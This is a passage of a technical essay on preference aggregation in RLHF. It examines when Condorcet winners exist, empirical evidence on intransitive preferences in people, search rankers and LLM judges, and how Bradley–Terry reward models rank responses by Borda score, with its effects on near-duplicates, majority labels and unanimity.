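How far these theorems extend beyond uniform rankings depends on how Liu and colleagues define what they call the Luce model. In their introduction, they describe a case in which one ranking has a large weight, so that people choose it with high probability, and claim that the probability of a winner still goes to zero. This can't be true if people choose that ranking with a fixed high probability. If each of three labelers independently picks it with probability 0.9, then with probability 0.972 at least two of them pick it, and its top response is a winner no matter how many other responses there are.

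The formal definition instead gives each response i a positive weight λi. A labeler ranks the responses by picking a first choice with probability proportional to its weight, then picking a second from the rest in the same way, and so on. This is usually called the Plackett–Luce model, although a footnote in the paper distinguishes the two.

Under this definition, a random labeler prefers i to j with probability λi/(λi + λj), which is the Bradley–Terry model. The population therefore has no cycles and always has a Condorcet winner, the response with the largest weight. The cycles in the theorems appear only when counting the votes of a few labelers drawn from this population. A 2–1 defeat is real if those labelers are the only people whose preferences matter, but a cycle of such defeats is sampling error if they are a sample of future users.

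The theorems also require every weight to lie between two positive constants, A and B, that stay fixed as the number of responses grows. One response can still be a clear favourite over another. If B is ten times A, the best response can beat the worst 91% of the time. But no response can stay near the top of every labeler's ranking as more rivals are added. Suppose the best response has a weight of 10 and faces 10,000 rivals with a weight of 1. Each labeler will prefer about 909 of the rivals to it on average, and with only three labelers, at least two will probably prefer the same rival to the best response.

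The explicit upper bound on the probability of a winner is also too loose at realistic sizes. For three labelers and equal weights, it drops below 1 only at around 10³⁰ responses. Liu and colleagues' simulations support the rate for three to six labelers and 100 to 400 responses. In those simulations, however, all but one of the responses have equal weight, and even that one beats each of the others at most 62% of the time.

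### When one response is plainly better

These theorems are not very informative about responses that clearly differ in quality. Suppose a random labeler from the population prefers one response to any given rival with probability at least 1 − p, and three labelers vote independently. A given rival gets at least two of the three votes with probability at most 3p² − 2p³. With K − 1 rivals, the probability that the good response is not the Condorcet winner is therefore at most (K − 1)(3p² − 2p³), whatever model the rankings follow.

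With 100 responses and p = 0.01, the good response is the Condorcet winner at least 97% of the time. With ten responses and p = 0.1, the guaranteed rate is only about 75% with three labelers but over 99% with nine.

With more labelers, even a modest advantage is enough to make a Condorcet winner likely. Suppose each labeler prefers one response to each of 999 others with probability 0.6, as in Liu and colleagues' model with weights of 1.5 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, the probability that the response fails to win a majority of 500 labelers against a given rival is at most e^(−10). It therefore beats all 999 with probability at least 95%. For a fixed advantage, the number of labelers needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of responses.

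*Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* (Caizergues, Durand and colleagues, 2025) studies this opposite limit, where the number of options is fixed and the number of voters grows. One example is the Mallows model, in which a voter's ranking is less likely the more adjacent swaps separate it from a shared reference ranking. The probability that the reference ranking's first choice is the Condorcet winner tends to 1, even if voters' rankings cluster only weakly around the reference.

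Sauermann makes a similar point about friends choosing a holiday rental from a long list. If every ranking were equally likely, they would almost never find a rental that beat all the others, but some rentals are better than others, so a group can usually agree on one. *TASTE* (2026) gives a hint of such shared taste. Designers ranked AI-generated designs on nine criteria, and on each one their rankings produced no more cycles than uniformly random rankings would. The negative results are more relevant when a developer draws thousands of similar samples from one model and asks three people to judge them. In practice, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, labelers typically rank only a few responses.

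### A winner in every context at once

Das and colleagues assume that every context has a winner, which is much less likely than most contexts having one, as the earlier example with 1,000 contexts showed. Even with 100 independent contexts, each with a 95% chance of having a winner, the probability that they all have one is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. To raise that probability to 95%, each context would need a 99.95% chance of having a winner.

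Real contexts are not independent. If the same disagreement prevents a winner in many related contexts, the failures will cluster, and the probability that all 100 contexts have a winner could be as high as 95%, although the expected number without one is still five.

A structural assumption avoids this multiplication. If every context has a latent reward, or users' rankings are single-peaked in every context, a winner exists in all of them, no matter how many there are. Spot checks give a much weaker guarantee. If a developer tests 100 randomly chosen contexts and finds a winner in every one, up to about 3% of all contexts could still have no winner, at the 95% confidence level.

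## Do real preferences contain cycles?

Researchers who look for intransitive preferences in people, search engines and language models often report finding them. But they use "intransitive" for three different findings, and only one of these implies that a learner has no best action to find.

| Finding | What the preference matrix contains | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Violation of strong transitivity | A beats B and B beats C, but A beats C less often than the larger of those two probabilities | Any model that derives the probabilities from one score per action |
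| Majority cycle | A beats B, B beats C and C beats A | Any reward that matches all the majorities |
| No Condorcet winner | Every action loses to some other action | A single action that beats or ties all the rest |

With finitely many actions, each finding in the table implies the ones above it but not the ones below. The ordered table violates strong transitivity but has no cycle, and the four responses y1 to y4 contain a cycle but still have a winner. So a violation of strong transitivity is weak evidence that there is no winner, and a cycle is somewhat better evidence.

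### Cycles that come from sampling noise

A small sample can show a cycle where none exists. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with probability 0.55, and judges compare each pair 21 times. For each pair, the observed majority favours the truly preferred action with probability q, about 0.68. An apparent cycle arises if only the majority between A and C is wrong, which has probability q²(1 − q), or if only that majority is right, which has probability q(1 − q)². The total is q(1 − q), or about 22%. It falls to about 7% with 201 comparisons per pair and below 0.1% with 1,001. If all three actions really tie, the probability of an apparent cycle is 25% for any odd number of comparisons per pair. A study of 50 actions has 19,600 triples, so if many pairs are close, some cycles will almost certainly appear by chance.

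Noise causes even more trouble for strong transitivity. If all three true probabilities are 0.7, the condition holds with equality, but a large sample will violate it about two thirds of the time, because A's observed share against C is the largest of the three only about a third of the time. Collecting more data makes these violations smaller but no less frequent.

*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) showed that counting cycles is also a poor way to measure how far preferences are from a ranking. If there are 102 items numbered 0 to 101 and the higher number always wins, reversing only the pair 0 and 2 creates one cyclic triple, while reversing only the pair 0 and 101 creates 100.

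### Tversky's lotteries

In 1969 Amos Tversky designed an experiment to produce cycles in individual people's choices. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) describes it in detail. Tversky used five lotteries, a to e, each with a slightly better chance of winning and a slightly smaller prize than the one before. He expected some people to ignore small differences in the chance of winning and take the larger prize, but to choose the better chance when the difference was large. If the chance rises by 1/24 at each step, someone who ignores differences of up to 2/24 will prefer a to b and b to d, but d to a.

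Eighteen students took a pretest, and Tversky invited back the eight whose choices showed the predicted pattern. Over five weekly sessions, they chose between the lotteries in each pair 20 times, and at the end of each session they played one of their chosen lotteries for real money. By Tversky's test, five of the eight significantly violated weak transitivity. A second experiment used hypothetical job applicants who differed in intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill.

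Statisticians have argued about the lottery data ever since. In 1985 Iverson and Falmagne found an error in Tversky's test. In 2014 Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober reanalysed the data with Bayes factors, which can provide evidence for transitivity as well as against it. Regenwetter and colleagues asked instead whether each person could have been switching between several consistent rankings. The next table gives the results that Ranyard and colleagues collect, along with their own.

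| Analysis | Criterion | Participants who fail it, out of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky | weak transitivity | 5 |
| Iverson and Falmagne | weak transitivity, corrected test | 1 |
| Ranyard and colleagues | weak transitivity, more accurate test | 3 |
| Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober | weak transitivity, Bayes factors | 6 |
| Regenwetter and colleagues | mixture of rankings | at most 2 |
| Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober | mixture of rankings, Bayes factors | 3 |

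### A different ranking each day

Regenwetter and colleagues explain their criterion with a story about a student who repeatedly offers his adviser a choice between two meeting places. She picks the alumni center over the library 20 times out of 30, the library over the coffee shop 20 times out of 30, and the coffee shop over the alumni center 20 times out of 30. The student begins to doubt that she is rational. But she always picks the place nearest to where she has just taught, so her preferences on any given day form a consistent ranking. The ranking changes because she teaches in a different building on each of her three days on campus.

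A mixture of rankings can't produce every set of choices. It has to satisfy the triangle inequality,

f(x, a, b) + f(x, b, c) − f(x, a, c) ≤ 1.

Any single ranking satisfies the triangle inequality, because a ranking that puts a above b and b above c must also put a above c. A mixture of rankings is an average of them, so it satisfies the inequality too. With five or fewer options, choices that satisfy all the triangle inequalities could have come from a mixture of rankings. Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's data and to more than 20 other studies of people and animals. They found violations no more often than the 5% expected by chance, and concluded that preferences are generally transitive.

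This conclusion is about the person's preferences at each moment, and it doesn't rule out cycles in the preference function. The adviser's choices are exactly the cyclic table, which satisfies the triangle inequality because 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. A learner who doesn't know the day, like one who doesn't know the user's type, faces a cycle with no winner however rational the adviser is. Weak transitivity is the condition that matters to that learner, and the reanalyses disagree widely about how many of Tversky's eight participants violate it, with counts ranging from one to six.

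Ranyard and colleagues write that several later studies reproduced Tversky's basic finding, while *Risky decision making* lists three attempts that did not. In four replications that used Tversky's lotteries, adjusted for currency and inflation, Bayes factors gave strong evidence against weak transitivity for just over 20% of participants and against a mixture of rankings for about a quarter. One of the four studies originally classified participants with a numerical index of intransitivity. In a commentary on that study, *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) objected that no model of choice supported the index and reclassified the participants by the two formal criteria. Some people therefore probably do have cyclic preferences over these lotteries. But Tversky chose the lotteries to provoke cycles, so they are a poor guide to how common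 cycles are in ordinary choices.

### Testing for transitivity instead of against it

Most of these tests assume transitivity and look for evidence against it. If such a test finds none, the preferences may be transitive, or there may be too little data. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) instead assumes that weak transitivity fails, so rejecting that assumption supports weak transitivity.

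The test looks for the violation that best fits the data. Suppose judges compare every pair n times. For the loop in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each observed proportion p that is below 1/2 adds a penalty of

2n[p ln(2p) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p))].

A proportion of at least 1/2 adds nothing to the penalty because it agrees with the loop. The test computes the penalty for both directions of the loop in every triple of items and keeps the smallest. If the smallest penalty exceeds 4.23, the test rejects intransitivity at the 5% level.

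Suppose that in 100 comparisons of each pair, A beats B 55 times, B beats C 55 times and A beats C 60 times. These majorities fit the ranking A, B, C, but the loop in which B beats A, C beats B and A beats C has a penalty of only 2.0, so the test can't rule out a cycle. With 300 comparisons per pair and the same percentages, the penalty is 6.0, which is large enough to accept weak transitivity.

The threshold does not depend on the number of items. Adding items creates more triples that might be cyclic, but a single plausible cycle is enough to stop the test from declaring transitivity. In Toyoda's simulations with 3 to 15 items, the rate of false declarations stayed close to 5% even when some pairs were exactly tied. The rate for an older test, which assumes no near-ties, rose well above 5% in the same situation. Toyoda's test requires the same number of comparisons for every pair, which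 preference datasets for language models rarely have, and Toyoda demonstrates it only on simulated data.

### Compact districts and similar images

Some well-known examples of human intransitivity contain no cycle. In a 2017 study by Kaufman and colleagues, people looked at maps of two legislative districts and chose the more compact one. Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, pick out three of these districts. District A beat B 100% of the time, B beat C 67% of the time, and A beat C 70% of the time. Strong transitivity would require A to beat C every time. But the majorities still follow the ranking A, B, C, and A is the Condorcet winner because it beats both of the others.

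Bower and Balzano suggest that people notice different features in different pairs. A's outline differs so obviously from the other two that people judge by outline alone, while B and C look alike, so people have to consider all their features. Disagreement between people could produce exactly the same percentages, for example if 67% ranked the districts A, B, C, 3% ranked them A, C, B, and 30% ranked them C, A, B.

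Si tested which kind of explanation fits better in two other experiments, one on snack foods and one in which people judged the similarity of images. In both, the pooled choices violated strong transitivity. Differences between people explained more of the data than differences in how hard the pairs were to compare, even though the model based on differences between people allows fewer patterns. A violation of strong transitivity in pooled data is therefore not good evidence that any individual is inconsistent.

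### Search rankers

Simulations of web search provide direct evidence about missing Condorcet winners. Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues (2018), in *Copeland Dueling Bandits*, used 136 rankers from a Microsoft dataset, as did Dudík and colleagues. Each ranker orders documents by a single feature, such as PageRank. To compare two rankers, the simulation mixes their result lists and infers a preference from a simulated user's clicks. Zoghi and colleagues ran 400,000 comparisons for every pair, which brought the standard error of each estimated win probability below 0.1 percentage points.

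They then drew 10,000 random sets of rankers for each set size from 1 to 136 and counted how many had a Condorcet winner. The share fell rapidly as the sets grew, from 100% for two rankers (barring ties) to zero for all 136, since the full set has no winner. Dudík and colleagues saw the same rapid fall and called the assumption that a winner exists too unreliable to be practical.

The result depends on how the simulated user behaves. Both groups modelled someone researching a broad topic, who keeps reading after finding a good document. When Zoghi and colleagues instead simulated a user looking for one particular page, or an idealised user, the full set of 136 rankers had a winner. That winner would also win any smaller set that contained it, so a random half would have a winner at least half the time. Zoghi and colleagues suspect that someone researching a topic produces more intransitivity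 by exploring more of the list. Dudík and colleagues consider the researching user more realistic than the idealised one, who examines every document.

These figures are weak evidence about whether an individual query has a best list of results, because the simulation averages over many queries. A ranker is a policy that maps every query to a list. As the example with three types of user showed, a small class of policies can lack a winner even when every context has one. The clicks also come from a model based on experts' relevance labels, so we can't use them to measure how often real users' preferences form cycles.

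### Language models as judges

Developers increasingly use language models to compare responses, so the models' own consistency matters. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters on four tasks with 50 items each. Depending on the task, the models chose the funnier of two jokes, the person a runaway car should hit, the US city with more people, or the isotope with the longer half-life.

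Every model repeatedly judged all 1,225 pairs in a task. Chawla and colleagues used four wordings of the prompt, showed each pair in both orders, and labelled the options with random letters, since language models can be sensitive to wording, order and labels.

Their test statistic measures violations of strong transitivity. They sorted the items by Borda score and considered every triple in that order. For each triple, they compared the probability that the first item beats the third with the larger of two others, the probability that the first beats the second and the probability that the second beats the third. They recorded any shortfall, or zero if there was none, and averaged these values over all triples. Noise alone makes this average positive, so they also fitted an increasing curve that predicts each probability from the gap in Borda scores, simulated 1,000 datasets from the curve,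 and measured the average shortfall in those.

The real shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated one in nearly all combinations of model and task, and it remained larger when each wording and order was analyzed separately. The excess varied widely, with a median across wordings and orders of 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas but only 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. An excess of 0.0002 is statistically detectable but has little practical importance.

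The separate analyses control for wording better than for order. Within each one, the item with the lower number in the dataset always came first, or always came second. Suppose that, without order bias, item 2 beats item 3 with probability 0.7, item 3 beats item 1 with probability 0.7, and item 2 beats item 1 with probability 0.8. Suppose also that coming first adds 0.1 to an item's probability of winning. If the lower-numbered item always comes first, the three probabilities become 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7, which violate strong transitivity although the underlying preferences don't. The pooled analysis avoids this problem by using both orders equally, but it mixes the four wordings. Keeping the wording fixed while averaging over the two orders would rule out both wording and order as explanations.

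Chawla and colleagues also give an example of a majority cycle. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. But their statistic doesn't count such cycles, and it can be large even when one item beats all the others.

### One ordering or several

To explain the violations, Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model behaves as if it contained several consistent orderings and drew one at random for each answer. They fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models, each with its own scores, its own share of the answers and its own probability of choosing at random instead of using the scores. They summarised each fit by an effective number of orderings, which is 1 if a single ordering accounts for all the answers and rises as the shares become more even.

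This number ranged from 1.00 to 4.89. It was 1.00 in eight of the 28 combinations of model and task:

- Gemma 3 12B on jokes, cities and isotopes
- Gemma 4 31B on the car dilemmas, cities and isotopes
- OLMo 3 7B on isotopes
- Qwen 3.6 35B on jokes

These eight cases are a problem for the explanation. A single Bradley–Terry model with added coin tosses still satisfies strong transitivity, yet the earlier test found violations in all eight, with median excesses from 0.011 to 0.077. Something other than a mixture of rankings, such as order effects or pairs that are unusually hard to compare, must have caused the violations. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't distinguish several orderings from noise correlated across items.

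Chawla and colleagues held out all the comparisons of some pairs and predicted them from the rest. The mixture matched or beat a single Bradley–Terry model in most cases. The gains were largest for the car dilemmas and the isotopes, and small or absent for jokes and cities.

They also fitted the mixture to human votes on the car dilemmas and found three groups of preferences. The largest, with 59% of the weight, protected children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, protected doctors and executives at the expense of children and pregnant women, and the remaining 15% followed neither pattern. Here the rankings plausibly belong to different people.

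The questions about cities and isotopes have correct answers, so a true score exists, but the models still violated strong transitivity. DeepSeek-R1 14B, for example, was inconsistent about Denver, the 19th largest US city. Two of its fitted orderings, with a combined weight of 41%, put Denver third among the 50 cities, while the dominant ordering put it 41st. About 14% of the triples that included Denver violated strong transitivity, compared with an average of under 6%. Intransitive answers can therefore come from a judge's mistakes about particular items, so they don't show that the items lack a score.

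### Baselines and benchmarks

Intransitive judges can also make leaderboards unstable. According to Chawla and colleagues, *Investigating non-transitivity in LLM-as-a-judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) found that when a language model is the judge, the ranking of the competitors depends on the baseline they are all compared with. In the cyclic table, for example, C does best against baseline A, but A does best against baseline B.

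But a ranking can depend on the baseline without a cycle. In the ordered table, A does better than B against baseline A, because A ties with itself and B wins 45% of the time. Against baseline C, B does better, winning 95% of the time to A's 55%. A ranking that changes with the baseline therefore shows that strong transitivity fails, but finding out whether the competitors form a cycle requires comparing them with each other.

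Benchmarks can produce real majority cycles when they combine several criteria. Gordienko and colleagues searched each of the 57 MMLU subjects for three models and three metrics of accuracy or efficiency that produced a majority cycle, and found at least one such combination in 51 subjects. But the benchmark covers 23 models, which make 1,771 triples, and about 98 of those triples would form cycles if three metrics ranked the models at random. Finding at least one cycle is therefore little evidence of how common cycles are or whether any model beats all the others.

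### People judging model responses

Very little of this evidence concerns people comparing several responses to the same prompt, which is the kind of judgment RLHF depends on. The studies of people above used lotteries, snacks, images and maps. Makur and Singh's analysis of the LMSYS leaderboard used human judgments of model responses, but it tested whether scores fit those judgments, not whether the preferences form cycles. *TASTE* found that designers' rankings produced no more cycles than random rankings would, but that could still be many.

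The usual training data can't show whether people's preferences contain cycles. Each response typically appears in only one comparison, as Sun and colleagues point out, so no cycle would appear in the data even if people's preferences had many.

Testing directly for cycles would take many judgments. If the observed majorities among three responses were 55%, 55% and 60%, Toyoda's test would need more than 200 judgments per pair to rule out a cycle, or over 600 for a single prompt. Far fewer would be enough if the majorities were clearer. A study could begin with prompts where people have strong preferences, but it would miss those with close majorities, where cycles are hardest to rule out.

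## What does a Bradley–Terry reward learn when its assumptions fail?

Developers usually fit a Bradley–Terry reward without knowing whether the preferences come from scores. If the preferences don't come from scores, the fit still produces a reward, but its ranking of responses depends on which ones the developer compared and how often. Under simple sampling conditions, the reward ranks responses by Borda score, which can put another response above the Condorcet winner.

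### The closest Bradley–Terry model

The logistic loss on a comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the observed result. Suppose a beats b with true probability f and the model predicts q. The expected loss is

−f ln q − (1 − f) ln(1 − q).

This is the loss of a perfect prediction plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence

KL(f, q) = f ln(f/q) + (1 − f) ln((1 − f)/(1 − q)),

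which is zero when q = f and grows as q moves away from f. Training can reduce only the divergence. Pukdee and colleagues conclude that minimising the logistic loss finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true preference function, where the distance is the average divergence over pairs and each pair counts in proportion to how often the data compare it. If the preferences do follow Bradley–Terry, the fit recovers the right probability for every pair in the data.

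If the Bradley–Terry assumptions don't hold, the learned reward depends on which pairs the developer compares. The next table shows what Bradley–Terry learns from the ordered table with unlimited data, first when the developer compares all three pairs equally often, and then when every comparison involves C.

| | True probability | Fit to all pairs | Fit to pairs with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.06 |
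| B over C | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| A over C | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.55 |

When the scores are fitted to all pairs, each prediction is off by 0.16. When they are fitted to only two pairs, they can match both exactly, but the prediction for A against B, which nobody compared, is off by 0.49. Both fits rank B above A, although A beats B.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, divide the misfit into two parts. Their reward model scores a response through an embedding, a list of numbers representing the text. The "embedding loss" comes from giving different responses the same embedding, and the "agreement cost" is the remaining gap between the preferences and the scores. Their example is the cyclic table. If the embedding distinguishes all three responses, the best reward scores them equally and predicts 1/2 for every pair, so the whole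 misfit is agreement cost. If the embedding merges A and C, their average chance of being preferred to B is 1/2, and the whole misfit is embedding loss. The predictions and the total loss are the same in both cases.

Making an embedding richer never raises the lowest loss a reward model could achieve, because the model need not use the extra features. Dong and colleagues argue that a richer embedding can make the fit worse because it exposes more cycles. On three real datasets, the total misfit was often lowest for an embedding of intermediate size, but this must have a cause other than the extra cycles, such as limited data.

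### Why the fit ranks actions by Borda score

Fix a context, and suppose the developer draws both candidates independently from a distribution D over actions. Suppose also that each action has its own score, which the fit can adjust freely. The Borda score of a against this distribution is

Borda(a) = Σ D(c) f(x, a, c), summed over all actions c.

The sum includes a itself, which contributes D(a)/2.

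To find the best scores, consider what happens to the loss when r(a) increases slightly. On a comparison between a and c, the expected loss changes at the rate σ(r(a) − r(c)) − f(x, a, c), where σ is the logistic function. This is the predicted probability that a wins minus the true one. Each opponent c appears in proportion to D(c), so at the minimum these errors must average to zero:

Σ D(c) [σ(r(a) − r(c)) − f(x, a, c)] = 0.

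Moving the second term to the other side gives

Borda(a) = Σ D(c) σ(r(a) − r(c)).

The fit therefore matches every action's average win rate, even if its prediction for every individual pair is wrong. In the fit to all pairs above, A's predicted chance of winning is 0.16 too low against B and 0.16 too high against C, so the errors cancel in A's average.

The right-hand side is an increasing function of r(a), and the function is the same for every action because all actions are compared with the same opponents. So one action has a higher fitted reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

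Halpern and colleagues trace the win-rate equation back to Zermelo, who assumed the strengths were real. They credit a 2009 paper by Anderson and colleagues with the version closest to this theorem, which Siththaranjan and colleagues later restated for RLHF.

The theorem requires finite optimal scores, which always exist if every probability is strictly between 0 and 1. It also depends on the logistic link. With Thurstone's normal curve, the errors have unequal weights in the equation, so the average win rates need not match. If the developer chooses pairs in some other way, such as always including C, different actions face different opponents and the last step of the proof fails.

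### When the Condorcet winner comes second

In the ordered table, the Borda scores, which weight the other two actions equally, are 0.55 for A (the Condorcet winner), 0.70 for B and 0.25 for C. The fitted reward therefore ranks B first, because B beats C much more often than A does.

How much this matters depends on how often C appears. Let α, β and γ be the shares of A, B and C among the candidates. Then

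Borda(A) − Borda(B) = 0.05α + 0.05β − 0.40γ = 0.05 − 0.45γ,

since the shares add up to 1. A comes first only if γ is below 1/9. A developer whose model writes C 10% of the time will therefore learn that A is best, while one whose model writes it 20% of the time will learn that B is best, from the same annotators with the same opinions.

An option that an outright majority ranks first may still not receive the highest Bradley–Terry reward. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), three people out of five rank the colours blue, red, green, and the other two rank them red, green, blue. Red wins 7 of its 10 individual comparisons and blue wins 6, so red has the higher Borda score. Red's lead depends on green's share of the candidates, even though everyone prefers red to green. If the shares are unequal, red leads only when green makes up more than a fifth of the candidates.

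The Bradley–Terry fit can't rank a strict Condorcet winner last. The winner's Borda score is above 1/2, and the average Borda score, weighted by D, is always 1/2, so at least one other action must score lower.

Reinforcement learning can turn a modest difference in reward into a large difference in behaviour. With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the ideal policy produces each response with probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(βr), where β now denotes the strength of optimisation. Suppose the starting model writes A, B and C equally often. The fitted rewards are 0 for A, 0.44 for B and −0.89 for C. At β = 1, the trained model writes B 52% of the time and A 34%. At β = 5, it writes B 90% of the time and A 10%, although most people prefer A to B.

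Das and colleagues remark that the Condorcet winner is also the Borda winner, but that the converse is false. The first claim is true under Bradley–Terry, which they assume, but not for general preference functions, as the ordered table shows.

Strong transitivity guarantees that no action has a higher Borda score than a Condorcet winner. Let a be a Condorcet winner, and take any other action b and any opponent c. If b beats or ties c, strong transitivity implies that a beats c at least as often as b does. If b loses to c, a still does better than b because a beats or ties c. This holds for every opponent, so a's Borda score is at least as high as b's, whatever the distribution D.

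Weak transitivity is not enough, because the ordered table satisfies it. Moderate transitivity is not enough either, even in He and Natenzon's stricter sense, because raising A's chance against C to 0.56 satisfies their definition but leaves B well ahead. The second half of the remark also needs correcting. Under Bradley–Terry, the action with the highest reward wins by both criteria, so a Borda winner is always a Condorcet winner, at least in the weak sense.

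### Near-duplicate responses

Language models often write the same answer in many slightly different ways, and each version adds to that answer's share of the candidates. Suppose a dataset for the ordered table contains five wordings of A, four of B and one of C, all equally likely to appear. C's share is 1/10, so the wordings of A have the highest reward. Adding a second wording of C, the worst answer, raises its share to 2/11 and gives the wordings of B the highest reward.

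Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, define what it means for a reward fit to be robust to near-duplicate responses. If a new response is close enough to an existing one, adding it should change the existing rewards by an arbitrarily small amount, and the two responses should receive almost the same reward. They prove that the standard Bradley–Terry fit, with a penalty on large scores, does not meet this condition.

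Procaccia and colleagues' remedy weights each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other candidate. It then multiplies the loss on each pair by both responses' weights. In their example, the possible responses fill a square, and three candidates at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third at (0.9, 1) lowers the first two weights only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24, and the third response and its copy together have a weight of 0.42. They prove that the method is robust to near-duplicates if people's rewards change gradually across the space.

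Procaccia and colleagues also tested the weighted fit on descriptions of Paris written by GPT-4o mini. The same model simulated three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The standard fit gave descriptions of romance the highest average reward, but art came first when the dataset included extra near-duplicates. The weighted fit gave similar rewards on both datasets. The researchers point out that they can't tell from one constructed example how often near-duplicates cause trouble in practice.

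The weighted reward still ranks responses by an average win rate, but the opponent now comes from the whole space instead of the developer's sample, so the choice of space matters. In the Paris experiment, the space was a high-dimensional cube containing the embeddings, and there is no obvious reason why the volume around an embedding would measure how much an answer should count. Halpern and colleagues note that the method replaces finding duplicates with deciding which responses are close.

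### Majority-vote labels

According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers collect several judgments of a pair and keep only the majority verdict. With enough judgments, this turns every probability above 1/2 into 1 and every probability below 1/2 into 0. An action's average win rate is then the share of opponents it beats, with ties counting half. Ranking by this share is Copeland's rule if all actions appear equally often.

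This moves A into first place in the ordered table. A strict Condorcet winner always comes first under these labels, even if the shares are unequal, because it beats every action except itself, while each other action fails to beat itself and also loses to the winner.

A panel of three prefers A to B only 57% of the time, and B still has the higher Borda score. With equal shares and independent votes, A's score exceeds B's only when each panel has at least 19 members.

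Majority labels discard the size of each majority, so a 51% preference counts as much as a unanimous one. If the majorities form a complete ranking, no finite scores are optimal, because widening the gaps between scores always improves the fit. A small penalty on squared scores makes the optimal scores finite, and Procaccia and colleagues' equations imply that these scores still rank the options by win rate when all pairs have equal weight.

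These results help reconcile the Borda theorem with two claims that seem to contradict it. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* likens reward modelling to finding a Copeland winner. This holds in the paper's example, where every preference is either certain or tied, but not in general. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which RLHF does respect majorities. Dong and colleagues describe the condition as having a single evaluator label each pair. With one label per pair, however, a fit is guaranteed to respect only the majorities in the dataset. In the ordered table, a single independent label for each pair would show A beating both of the others only 30% of the time.

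### Overruling a unanimous preference

With unrestricted scores, the Bradley–Terry fit at least respects unanimity. If everyone has a consistent ranking and prefers a to b, then anyone who prefers b to some c also prefers a to c. So a does at least as well as b against every other option, and it has the higher Borda score.

Real reward models can't fit a separate score for each response, because they have to score responses they have never seen. A simple alternative is a linear reward, which multiplies each feature of a response by a fitted weight and adds up the results. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that fitting a linear reward with the logistic loss, or with almost any other convex loss, can reverse a preference that everyone shares. Its construction uses six responses, and *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*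 (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that four are enough.

In a small example, two thirds of the people give the two features weights of 1 and 2, and the rest give them weights of −1 and 0.

| Response | Features | Value to the two thirds | Value to the rest | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (2, 1) | 4 | −2 | 0.87 |
| Q | (1, 1) | 3 | −1 | 0.54 |
| R | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S | (−0.01, 0.01) | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.001 |

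Everyone prefers S to R. But when each person always picks the response they value more and all pairs count equally, the fitted weights are about 0.33 and 0.21, so S gets a lower reward than R.

The five other pairs are all disputed and have large feature differences, so they largely determine the two weights. S and R are so similar that ranking them in the wrong order adds almost nothing to the loss. For the same reason, this mistake would hardly affect a trained model, which would produce S and R at nearly the same rate relative to the starting model. The theorem shows that there is no guarantee against reversals, but it doesn't show that large ones are common.

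Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the failure can still occur with more flexible reward models, both polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks of any fixed width with bounded parameters. Their counterexample for degree d uses d(d + 1) + 2 responses, which is 112 for degree 10. A flexible enough model can fit any one of these datasets correctly, but for each fixed degree the failure occurs on some larger dataset.

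Majority labels don't help either. Ge and colleagues prove that any rule that outputs a linear reward and uses only the direction of each majority must sometimes violate unanimity. They propose a rule that builds the ranking from the top, at each step choosing the response with the highest Copeland score that a linear reward can place there without overruling a unanimous preference. Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual loss and change the data instead. Under suitable assumptions, they recover unanimity when the feature differences between compared responses all have the same length and are spread evenly over all directions. Real datasets are unlikely to meet this condition, and even when it holds, the fitted reward can contradict majorities.

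The newest proposal, from Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, lets the reward depart from linearity where necessary. It adds a separate correction to each response's reward and minimises the total correction needed to respect every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as cycles allow. New responses have no such correction, so a second version of the method also penalises mistakes made by the linear part alone. On a dataset with labels from individual annotators, its linear reward violated about 16% fewer unanimous and majority preferences than a linear Bradley–Terry fit. The paper also points out a wrong but fixable parameter value in Ge and colleagues' proof.

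Large groups of annotators rarely agree completely. Hollender and Kraiczy think unanimity matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. In that case, one response could be worse than another on every principle and still receive the higher reward.

### The case for Borda

A developer might want a Borda ranking even when a Condorcet winner exists. Jamieson, Katariya and colleagues (2015) give an extreme example in *Sparse Dueling Bandits*. Action c beats every other action with probability 0.51. Action b loses narrowly to c but always beats the rest. They argue that b is clearly the better choice if, say, the actions are T-shirt designs.

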